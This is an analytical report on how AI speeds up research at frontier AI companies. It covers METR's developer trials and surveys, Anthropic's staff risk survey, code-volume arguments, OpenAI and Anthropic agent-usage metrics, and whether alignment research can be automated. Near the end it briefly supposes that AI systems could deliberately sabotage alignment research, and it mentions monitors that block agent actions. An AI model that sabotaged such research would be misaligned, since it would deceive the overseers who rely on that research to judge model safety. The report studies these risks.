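METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) that the results were unreliable.

METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers, a 1.22x speed-up, and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger, because the developers who gained most from AI had become the least willing to take part. Many refused to do half their work without it. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do those tasks without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but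 20 without it.

For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI reduces six of them to nine hours each and the other four to one hour each. All ten would take 100 hours without AI and 58 with it, a speed-up of 1.72. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial compares 60 hours with 54 and finds a speed-up of 1.11.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably worsened the selection bias. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not say how long a task had taken them. Others produced work of different quality with and without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI.

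This design becomes a less accurate indicator as AI becomes more useful. A company that relied on it could see its measured uplift level off while its real uplift was still rising. METR has considered several alternatives. Higher pay and a shorter, more intensive trial might persuade people to accept working without AI. Giving everyone a fixed list of tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, though the tasks might be less realistic. METR could also randomise by developer, so that each person uses AI for all tasks or none. That would remove much of the selection of tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would agree to take part, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect.

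### What 349 technical workers reported

Surveys avoid the problem of making people work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked about the value of their work in three ways. In one, respondents estimated how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. The medians for the three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2.

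Cadillac tasks could explain much of the difference between speed and value. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long to build by hand. If nothing else gets faster, the week's work would have taken 3.9 times as long without AI (0.9 + 0.1 × 30). The academic could truthfully report a speed-up of 3.9, even though the website is almost the only gain. METR had expected a larger gap between speed and value than it found.

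Respondents also estimated their uplift in value at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. March 2025 was in the middle of the period when METR's first trial measured a slowdown. The respondents were different people doing different work, so their estimate could still be right, but the developers in the trial also remembered a speed-up despite the measured slowdown.

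METR doubts the size of the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and corrected for overconfidence, but they may have overcorrected, or AI may be less useful for their work. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only one of the seven seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and even that person's gain seemed to be more in quantity than in value.

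Some evidence points the other way. Most answers were moderately consistent, and the median respondent would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI that month. METR regards the salary figure as weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the benefit of faster work, but still considers a typical gain of around twofold plausible. The survey does show that a "twofold uplift" milestone needs to be defined in terms of either speed or value, because these workers had already passed twofold on speed but only reached it on some versions of the value question.

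AI companies run similar surveys of their own staff. In an early one at Anthropic, employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. By March 2026 the median reported uplift in output at the company was fourfold, according to Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises the company for not making clear what that figure means, and suggests that a third party should survey employees, managers and leaders, preferably in the same way at every company. METR also recommends asking managers, who may judge the value of someone's work more soberly than the person doing it.

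### A staff survey as evidence of low risk

A company may also want its staff survey to show that AI is not very capable. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could take over an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools.

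According to METR's critical *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), the lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have been the same whether sixteen people all put the chance at 45% or all put it at one in a thousand. The survey's introduction stated that employees' answers would help decide whether the model reached a higher risk level, and a heading above the key question referred to abilities the company did not expect to see.

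Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds, and reported that no participant believed the model met it. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, which gave it no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But Anthropic did not question the employees whose answers implied low risk, so the follow-up could only shift the result toward lower risk. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR's original review objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no". METR expected the company to correct this.

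METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option such as "below 1%". It also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate progress without replacing researchers completely, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, METR thought it plausible that newer models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

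A survey like this can mislead even if everyone involved is honest. Surveying the same 16 people could support a reassuring risk report or an impressive product announcement, depending on which options they are given and which answers are rechecked. A milestone based on a staff survey should therefore fix the questions in advance, and ideally someone outside the company should ask them.

### When only part of the job gets faster

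Suppose a company does measure accurately how much AI speeds up coding. Researchers also read, plan experiments, interpret results and talk to colleagues, so the uplift for the whole job will be smaller. If coding took up a share f of their time before AI, and AI makes it s times faster, the uplift is:

uplift = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding and coding becomes eight times faster, the coding takes 2.5 hours. The other work still takes 20 hours, so the whole week's work takes 22.5 hours, an overall speedup of about 1.78 (40 / 22.5). Even if coding took no time, the overall speedup would be only 2.

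| Share of time spent coding | Coding 2 times faster | Coding 8 times faster | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5.00 |

Someone who does mostly conceptual alignment research might be in the top row, while an engineer who builds training systems might be in the bottom row. The same coding agent would then help people make models more powerful far more than it would help them decide whether those models are safe.

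The formula leaves out new work that AI creates. If the researcher in the example now spends five hours a week checking the agent's code, the uplift drops from 1.78 to 1.45. The formula also covers only the old tasks. Without the checking, the researcher saves 17.5 hours a week, and may use them to run experiments that would previously have taken too much time.

### Kwa's argument from eight times as much code

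In July 2026, Kwa used a different model to argue that researcher uplift at Anthropic was probably above 2. The company had reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day into the shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa asked how much more research this represented if AI helped only with code.

The simplest version of the argument uses a formula that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

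research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be one half. If researchers write eight times as much code and do the same amount of other work, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

This is well above 1.78, although both calculations use the numbers 8 and ½. In the bottleneck formula, 8 is the speed of coding, and the researcher still needs code and other work in the same proportions as before. In Kwa's model, 8 is the quantity of code, and additional code always adds some value, but less as it accumulates.

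The answer might seem to depend entirely on how well code can substitute for other work. Economists describe this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and extra code is useless without more of everything else. When σ is high, a researcher can largely replace one with the other, for instance by running many quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Kwa calculates what must be true at each value of σ for researchers to have chosen to produce eight times as much code:

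| σ | Speed-up in coding that this requires | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift comes out nearly the same whether or not extra code is very useful. If it is not, researchers would produce this much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would leave them far more time for other work. If it is, they would spend most of their time on coding, and a smaller speed-up would be enough. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because σ has almost no effect on the uplift when output has risen by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to eight.

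At σ = 0, Kwa's uplift formula becomes the bottleneck formula. In that case, researchers who used their time well would never produce more than twice as much code, because they would have no use for more. An eightfold rise in code would therefore rule out a strict bottleneck, as long as the code was worth writing.

Kwa's more cautious version assumes that AI speeds up routine code much more than important code. This lowers the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66, and Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

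### How the argument could fail

Kwa discusses three reasons the true uplift could be below 2. The most obvious is that AI writes longer code for the same purpose. In METR's first trial, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per completed task when they could use AI. Dividing by the middle value, 1.83, reduces the eightfold rise in code output to about 4.4, for which the cautious version of the model gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa thinks longer code can't explain most of the recent increase, because output rose from 2.5 to 8 times the baseline within about two quarters, when AI was already writing most of the code.

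Some of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to diagram how a project's tasks depend on one another, and redoing a project's entire statistical method to check one result. Finally, researchers may write code because it has become fun, even when something else would help their research more.

Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's and an author of both METR trials, accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa concluded too much from one number. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase might be closer to 2.5-fold than 8-fold. The Cobb-Douglas formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6.

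The argument depends mostly on Kwa's assumption that researchers use their time well, which is the reason for treating the quantity of code as evidence of its value. That assumption would be less safe if a company adopted merged code as a milestone, because employees who knew that managers were watching the figure would have a reason to merge more, whether or not the code helped anyone.

The result also depends heavily on β, which Kwa sets at one half while admitting substantial uncertainty. The uplift falls below 2 if β is less than a third. For a group that spent a fifth of its time coding, eight times as much code would imply an uplift of only 1.52. The eightfold figure is an average over everyone who contributes code at Anthropic, so it doesn't show what happened in the alignment teams. On the other hand, Kwa assumes that AI gives no help with reading, writing or analysis, which is surely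 too pessimistic. If AI made all that work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

Researcher uplift also differs from the pace of AI progress, which depends partly on computing power. In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its overall progress by well under a factor of two. Kwa considers this consistent with a higher researcher uplift, citing an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that an uplift of 2.83 would make overall progress 1.77 times as fast. METR has since used internal data to estimate the overall pace more directly, and AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

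### Nobody seems to have tested safety researchers

A limited search found no randomised trial of AI uplift among alignment or safety researchers, and no survey that gave separate figures for them. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) write that it is unclear whether productivity gains differ between safety teams and other teams. They recommend that companies find out, and say that staff surveys would take much less effort than trials but would be less objective.

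The nearest thing to a trial is the human baseline that Chen and colleagues collected, for which each researcher chose the failure they felt most confident about. But it compared people with agents, and a trial of uplift would have to compare researchers using AI with researchers working without it. In METR's survey, the closest group was probably METR's own staff, many of whom test AI systems for dangerous abilities. They reported the smallest gains, which might mean that AI helps less with safety work, or only that people at METR are wary of such surveys.

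### A trial with safety researchers

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes general standards for trials of how AI affects human performance. A trial of alignment research could borrow most of its design from METR's first study, with changes to deal with what went wrong in the second:

1. Research leads list real tasks that their teams need to do, each with a clear finishing point, such as running a specified experiment, auditing a model or writing a critique of a proposed safety argument. Participants can't withhold tasks, because they don't choose them.
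2. A researcher estimates how long each task will take without AI. These estimates help the analysts to adjust for differences in difficulty.
3. A random draw decides whether the researcher may use AI for the task. The draw is balanced within each researcher and each type of task, so that one fast worker or one group of easy tasks does not distort the comparison.
4. The researcher records time spent working and time spent waiting for an agent separately, and does no other work in the meantime.
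5. Two experts grade the finished work without knowing whether the researcher used AI. An editor first puts everything into one format, since AI-written text is often easy to recognise.

Grading matters because faster work may be worse. Suppose AI makes researchers 1.5 times faster, but reviewers accept only 60% of the work done with AI, compared with 90% of the work done without it. Researchers then produce acceptable work at 1.5 × 0.6 / 0.9 = 1.0 times the original rate, so there is no uplift. Analysts should also count the tasks that researchers gave up on, because otherwise a method that leads people to abandon difficult tasks will look fast.

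The number of tasks depends on how much their lengths vary. Analysts normally use the logarithm of the time, because a speed-up multiplies the time by some factor instead of subtracting a fixed number of hours. Assume a standard deviation of 0.8 in the natural logarithm, so that a task one standard deviation longer than a typical one takes about 2.2 times as long. For an 80% chance of detecting a real speed-up of r at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks needed in each arm of the trial is:

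n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.8² / (ln r)²

Detecting a 1.5-fold speed-up requires about 61 tasks with AI and 61 without. Detecting a twofold speed-up requires about 21 in each arm, and a 1.2-fold speed-up about 300 in each. If the 122 tasks in the 1.5-fold case took eight hours each on average, they would require 976 hours of work, which would cost about $146,000 at the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first trial. Adjusting for task difficulty could reduce the number of tasks needed.

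An AI company could afford this, and a government institute probably could too. Persuading people to work without AI would be harder, and may soon be impossible. A trial could instead let everyone use AI but randomly assign each person either the newest model or one from a year earlier. Few alignment researchers would refuse to take part. The trial would not measure total uplift, but it would show whether a year of progress in AI had made them any faster.

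Eight-hour tasks leave out research that takes months, and because the research leads choose the tasks, the trial can't show whether AI helps people decide what is worth studying. The critiques would also be hard to grade, because experts may disagree about what counts as good work. The trial should therefore report results separately for each type of task, even though each type would have too few tasks to reveal anything but a large effect.

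To find out whether AI helps alignment research less than it helps capabilities research, the company would have to run the same trial on both kinds of team. Detecting that one uplift is 1.5 times the other would take about 122 tasks in each of four groups, or roughly 490 in total, because both uplift estimates are uncertain.

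## Company records of how much research agents do

Even a trial with 490 tasks would cover only a tiny part of the work that agents do at an AI company. The company's own logs cover most of it, and producing them doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures from such logs. The figures matter because an automated alignment researcher may well appear first at one of these companies, but each company decided for itself what counted as a task, who graded it and which outcomes to leave out.

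### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it now had the automated research intern it had promised for that month. It defined an intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, made the measurements and judged the result.

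The definition is modest, since people may choose the task, specify it and direct the agent while it works, roughly as they do with human interns. However, it doesn't include a success rate, so an agent that finishes one in fifty multi-day tasks meets it, as does an agent that finishes 49 in fifty.

OpenAI published several kinds of evidence:

- In January the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August that researcher used more than $600 worth a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth.
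- In August researchers ran more experiments per active experimenter than in any month since tracking began in January 2025.
- Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support. Fewer people came to the office hours that some teams held for troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them.
- Agents ran for more hours than people worked.

Most of this is evidence of activity. OpenAI writes that such numbers are easy to collect but hard to interpret. It expects bottlenecks to keep research as a whole from speeding up as much as these figures have grown. OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot over the same period, so some of the extra experiments could be due to more computing power rather than agents.

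The support channel is a small but good piece of evidence, and agents do seem to fix infrastructure problems that once required a colleague. Presumably nobody was trying to reduce the number of questions to show progress, so gaming is an unlikely explanation for the drop. OpenAI also knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic. The drop doesn't show whether agents can choose a good experiment.

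### 3.1 agent-workdays

According to the announcement, by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the total time worked by humans.

Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, warned against reading this figure as three extra researchers for each human one. It measures machine hours, and 3.1 eight-hour workdays come to 24.8 hours, or about one agent running day and night for each person at work. Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, compared this to a factory that runs its machines for several shifts.

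If a researcher starts four agents in the morning and each runs for 6.2 hours, the total is 3.1 agent-workdays. The total is the same whether the agents complete four useful experiments, all run the same experiment, or all get stuck in a loop. If a better model then does the same work in half the time, the figure drops to 1.55, even though the research has improved. An employee could raise the number simply by leaving agents running overnight.

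OpenAI also defines the human side of the ratio broadly, counting everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The agent side omits some usage because the company's measurements do not cover every tool.

The figure of 3.1 is a bad measure of how much research the agents do, though none of this makes it a bad measure of how much OpenAI uses them. OpenAI encourages readers to confuse the two by describing agent-workdays "of effort". *The work now within reach*, an OpenAI essay about AI in business, reused the figure to argue that better models make more work worth doing.

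### Success by task length

OpenAI also tried to measure whether the agents succeeded. An AI classifier examined the tasks researchers had given agents, estimated how long each would have taken a person, and looked for evidence of the outcome. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several ranges of task length.

The agents still needed a lot of help, particularly on complex tasks. Over the last six months of the data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. This is probably the most useful number in the announcement for judging progress towards an automated researcher. If the share fell to a tenth while success rates held steady, agents would be doing up to a day's work at a time and people would rarely intervene.

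The evidence also falls short of the claim, because eight hours is one working day and the definition of an intern includes tasks that take a few days. The definition allows human direction, so a company could meet it with agents that need correcting every few hours. People presumably step in even more often on a three-day task.

OpenAI left tasks out of its success rate when the classifier could not determine their outcome. These tasks are unlikely to be a random sample. The exclusion probably removes more of the work that has no automatic check, because a doubtful interpretation of an experiment may not leave a clear record the way a failed test does. The success-rate graph also omits points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which avoids noise but can also remove rare kinds of task.

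Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and this affects the success rate. The rate rises if they learn what agents are bad at and keep those tasks for themselves, but falls if they come to trust agents more and delegate harder work. Grouping tasks by length removes some of this effect, but two six-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

A company needs a list of the parts of research before it can find out which ones agents do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, proposes one in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It worries that forecasters extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure. The list is modelled on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by their tasks. O\*NET's entry for computer research scientists is too vague for this purpose, since the first task it lists is to analyse problems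 and develop solutions involving computers.

Epoch AI divides the work of a frontier AI company into six phases and more than sixty tasks:

- Decide: choose what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design: develop research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: write code and assemble datasets.
- Run: carry out training and evaluation runs, and keep the hardware and the deployed models working.
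- Analyse: interpret experiments, study models and read other people's work.
- Communicate: report findings, give feedback and record decisions.

The researchers split a task whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They divided work that depends on taste more finely, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about when AI will be able to do such work. Participants in an earlier set of interviews, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, had already distinguished planning a research direction from planning the details of an experiment.

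OpenAI used the six phases to classify its agents' tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Every phase grew between January and August, including research and infrastructure code, which was already the largest in January. Technical help and run monitoring also increased notably. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of what the agents wrote.

This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities, but tokens are a poor measure of planning. A decision to abandon a project can take one sentence, while the code for an experiment may run to thousands of lines. Even if agents made every important decision in a laboratory, planning could still be a small share of their output.

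Counting decisions avoids this problem. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The users came from many occupations, so the result does not describe AI researchers in particular, but it does suggest that OpenAI's finding is not just a side effect of counting tokens. An automated alignment researcher would have to decide what to do as well as how to do it.

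### The 26% of work that Claude led

Eleven days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

"Led" has a specific meaning, because Anthropic adopted the scale that Epoch AI had published with its task list.

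| Level | Name | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps occasionally, for example by looking things up |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up parts of the task while a person drives |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large parts under close human direction |
| 4 | Leads | Does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

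A task that Claude led may therefore have included several interventions. More than 90% of the work Anthropic measured was at level 3 or above, but none reached level 5. By this measure, the share of research that Claude does alone is zero, not 26%.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level.

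Claude did the work, described it and graded it, and as in the experiment on ten alignment failures, closely related models may make the same mistakes. The records may also overstate the agent's contribution, since a log can contain every command an agent ran but little of what a researcher worked out away from the computer. Anthropic calls the measurements a prototype. An obvious next step would be for researchers to rate a sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

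The result depends on where the evaluator draws the line between levels 3 and 4. If over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and 26% was at level 4, then about 64% or more was at level 3. A slightly more lenient evaluator that moved one in ten of those tasks up a level would have reported 32%. An error of that size is much too small to explain the rise since February. But the rise may make the change look more sudden than it was, because many tasks can cross the line together after improving gradually for months.

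Weighting matters at least as much, because the same ratings could produce different indices under different weights. IT之家 reports the number of categories but no weights. If each of the 378 most specific categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them, and repairing a broken test could count as much as choosing the design of the next model. Weighting by the number of sampled tasks would favour work that comes in many small pieces, and weighting by staff time would favour work that agents have not yet sped up.

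Anthropic published its figures a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. High figures supported his argument, just as a favourable result supported OpenAI's claim to have met its goal. Both companies therefore had an interest in what they reported, though this is no reason to think that either invented anything.

The company also reported a figure similar to OpenAI's 3.1. 杨宸 writes in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at the same time in August. Like agent-workdays, this figure measures how many agents were running, not what they achieved.

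### The share of code

The share of code that AI writes is simpler to measure than the share of research, but it also depends on which code is counted. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code in the company's production systems, and over 90% if the count included scripts and experimental code.

People throw away many scripts after one use, so the lower figure is closer to the share of code that lasts. It is less clear which figure is better for measuring research, because a throwaway script may produce the most important result of the month.

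Neither figure translates directly into faster research. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into production, but that the company did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

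### How the denominator changes the answer

Suppose a research group gives agents 100 tasks in a month and records the outcome of each. It also estimates how many hours each task would have taken a person and scores the task for importance. A decision about what to study gets 30 points, because a bad decision can waste many experiments.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Hours each | Importance each | Autonomous success | Success with intervention | Failed | Uncertain |
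|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small code change | 60 | 1 | 1 | 45 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Experiment | 30 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Decision about what to study | 10 | 16 | 30 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The group can now report at least six versions of the "fraction completed autonomously".

| How the group counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every task equally | 53 of 100 tasks | 53% |
| Equally, without uncertain tasks | 53 of 87 tasks | 61% |
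| Equally, without uncertain or failed tasks | 53 of 77 tasks | 69% |
| By human hours | 93 of 400 hours | 23% |
| By human hours, without uncertain tasks | 93 of 272 hours | 34% |
| By importance | 69 of 450 points | 15% |

The 69% figure is the least defensible because it counts only successes, giving the share of them that needed no intervention. A company could still publish it by accident if it kept records only of finished work.

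Dropping the uncertain tasks raises the equal-weight figure moderately, from 53% to 61%. It raises the hours-weighted figure by almost half, from 23% to 34%, because most of the uncertain hours go to deciding what to study. Real records probably have the same pattern, since a group finds out within minutes whether a code change works but may need a year to find out whether it chose the right project.

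Weighting by importance comes closest to what people want to know but is also the easiest to adjust. If the group gave a decision 10 points instead of 30, the result would rise from 15% to 28%. Hours are less open to argument, although someone still has to estimate them. For an automated researcher, the hours-weighted figure with every task included seems the best single choice, provided the group also publishes the full table of outcomes so others can calculate the figure differently.

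All six figures leave out the tasks that nobody gave to an agent. If the researchers did another 40 tasks without agents, the agents' share by simple count would be 53 of 140, or 38%. OpenAI's success rates have this limitation because they cover only delegated work. Anthropic's index avoids it in principle by starting from records of the company's work in general.

The list of tasks also changes over time. In a study of its own staff, Anthropic found that AI led engineers to take on work they had previously neglected. Suppose a group does 100 tasks a year by hand, and then its agents add 200 small jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. The agents' share rises from zero to 67%, while the people still do the same 100 tasks. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because AI changes what work a company does.

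A company can measure the share of research that agents do on a fixed list of tasks, much as a price index follows a fixed basket of goods. Anthropic's comparison with February would be easier to interpret if Anthropic gave the result for tasks that people were already doing in February. But a fixed list goes out of date. Epoch AI acknowledges that future systems may advance in ways that don't resemble human research at all, and a list of human tasks would miss those advances. A company would need to report results for both the old list and a new one.

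### No separate figure for alignment research

A limited search found no company that reports how much of its alignment research is done by agents. OpenAI gives figures for its whole research organisation, and Anthropic gives one for all its AI research and development. The search found no comparable record from Google DeepMind.

An overall figure is a poor guide to a small part of the work. If safety research made up 10% of the work that Anthropic measured, the total would be 26% whether Claude led 80% of the safety work and 20% of everything else, or 8% of the safety work and 28% of everything else. An automated alignment researcher might be fairly close in the first case, but alignment research would be falling behind in the second.

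Epoch AI's phases do not solve this because they sort work by activity rather than purpose. Testing whether a model deceives people and testing whether it can write a better training algorithm both count as analysis. A company would also have to label each task by purpose.

The nearest published figure concerns computing power. During one week in July, safety research accounted for about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development. When the company counted only research and development that AI carried out, the share was about 12%.

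The higher share might mean that safety researchers rely on agents more than their colleagues do, or only that the second calculation leaves out the largest training runs, which use enormous amounts of computing power and are mostly for capabilities work. IT之家 reports Anthropic's cautions that it did not count work that improves both safety and capability as safety research, and that it left out the computing power used to run its safety classifiers. Safety research also tends to need less computing power than training a frontier model, so 6% of the computing power may represent a much larger share of the people and ideas.

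Computing power is easier to verify than ratings of tasks. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An auditor can compare a claim about computing power with the records of the machines, without having to judge whether an agent "led" or merely "collaborated". The auditor would still need to check the label on each job, because a company that wanted to look responsible could relabel a general evaluation as safety research.

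### What would make the records checkable

At present, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". A company that wanted outsiders to be able to check its figures could publish the following:

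1. The rule for selecting tasks, with the number of tasks that people did without agents.
2. The number of successes, failures, abandoned tasks and uncertain outcomes for each range of task length, including tasks of several days.
3. The definition of an intervention, and the number of interventions per task instead of only whether there was one.
4. The weights, which the company should fix before it sees the results, and the result under at least one other set of weights.
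5. The level of agreement between the AI grader and human experts who rated the same tasks independently.
6. All of these figures separately for alignment research and for capabilities research.

Most of this would require little new data. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August to report how often its monitoring system blocked one, so it evidently keeps detailed logs. OpenAI's classifier already detects interventions and estimates task length. The sixth item might need only a label for each team or project, although some projects serve both purposes and would need their own category.

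The tasks themselves are harder to publish because they reveal what a company is working on. An outside evaluator could instead inspect a random sample in private. Suppose an evaluator draws 300 of Anthropic's 15,000 tasks, and Claude has rated 78 of them, or 26%, as work that it led. Human experts agree on 60 of these and find 12 others that Claude rated too low. Their total is 72, or 24%, so the 26% figure is about right even though many individual ratings are wrong. A simple random sample of this size has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so it could confirm a rise from 1% to 26% but not one from 26% to 29%.

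Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations monitor key metrics such as these, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Even then, readers may have to take much on trust. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive internal data and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Counts of outcomes by task length should be easier to release than details of new training methods, because the counts would do little to help a competitor build a better model.

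## Expert judgement of research that has no score

Company logs can show that an agent finished a task, but not whether it chose a sensible experiment or drew the right conclusion from the result. Experts have to judge that, and they sometimes all make the same mistake. Some researchers think much of the research can be automated before this becomes a serious problem. Others think such shared mistakes could lead a developer to trust a dangerous model, even if no agent tried to deceive anyone.

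### Carlsmith's case for starting with experiments

Carlsmith's category of conceptual research covers only work that is hard to check. It excludes even Einstein's theory of relativity, because physicists could test its predictions and verify its mathematics.

Much alignment research is checkable. Carlsmith compares it to biology, physics and computer science, where people have a decent record of telling good work from bad. Companies will also want AI systems that can do those sciences, so they have a commercial reason to solve any remaining evaluation problems. Carlsmith therefore expects that once AI can automate other sciences, it should be able to automate this part of alignment research too, unless the systems deliberately sabotage it.

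People have a worse record in philosophy and in predicting the distant future. Carlsmith hopes that agents can first do a lot of checkable research, and that some of it will make the rest easier to evaluate. For example, experiments might show when a model that learned to answer honestly on questions people can check will also answer honestly on questions they can't. Carlsmith is also cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP won't require a major conceptual advance that people can't test through its predictions.

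### Experiments that measure the wrong thing

In the replies to the essay, one critic objected that ordinary experiments rest on conceptual work too. The critic looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, and found figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. According to the critic, one of the experiments measured how quickly the chemical clears the gap between two cells rather than how quickly it is reabsorbed. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers, so finding the mistake requires someone to suspect that the researchers misunderstood their own measurement. The critic expects some empirical alignment papers to have the same fault but does not know which.

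Carlsmith replied that people can probably test the explanation once somebody suggests it, so the example still belongs to normal science. The critic answered that this addresses only half of the problem. If an AI system reports that a paper is missing a key idea, a person can usually check the idea, but nobody can check a report that nothing is missing.

Even checking the ideas takes work, because many of them will be bad. Drucker and Mahowald had one copy of a language model propose counterexamples to a definition and another copy repair the definition, across 20 concepts and thousands of rounds. Experts judged many of the counterexamples invalid.

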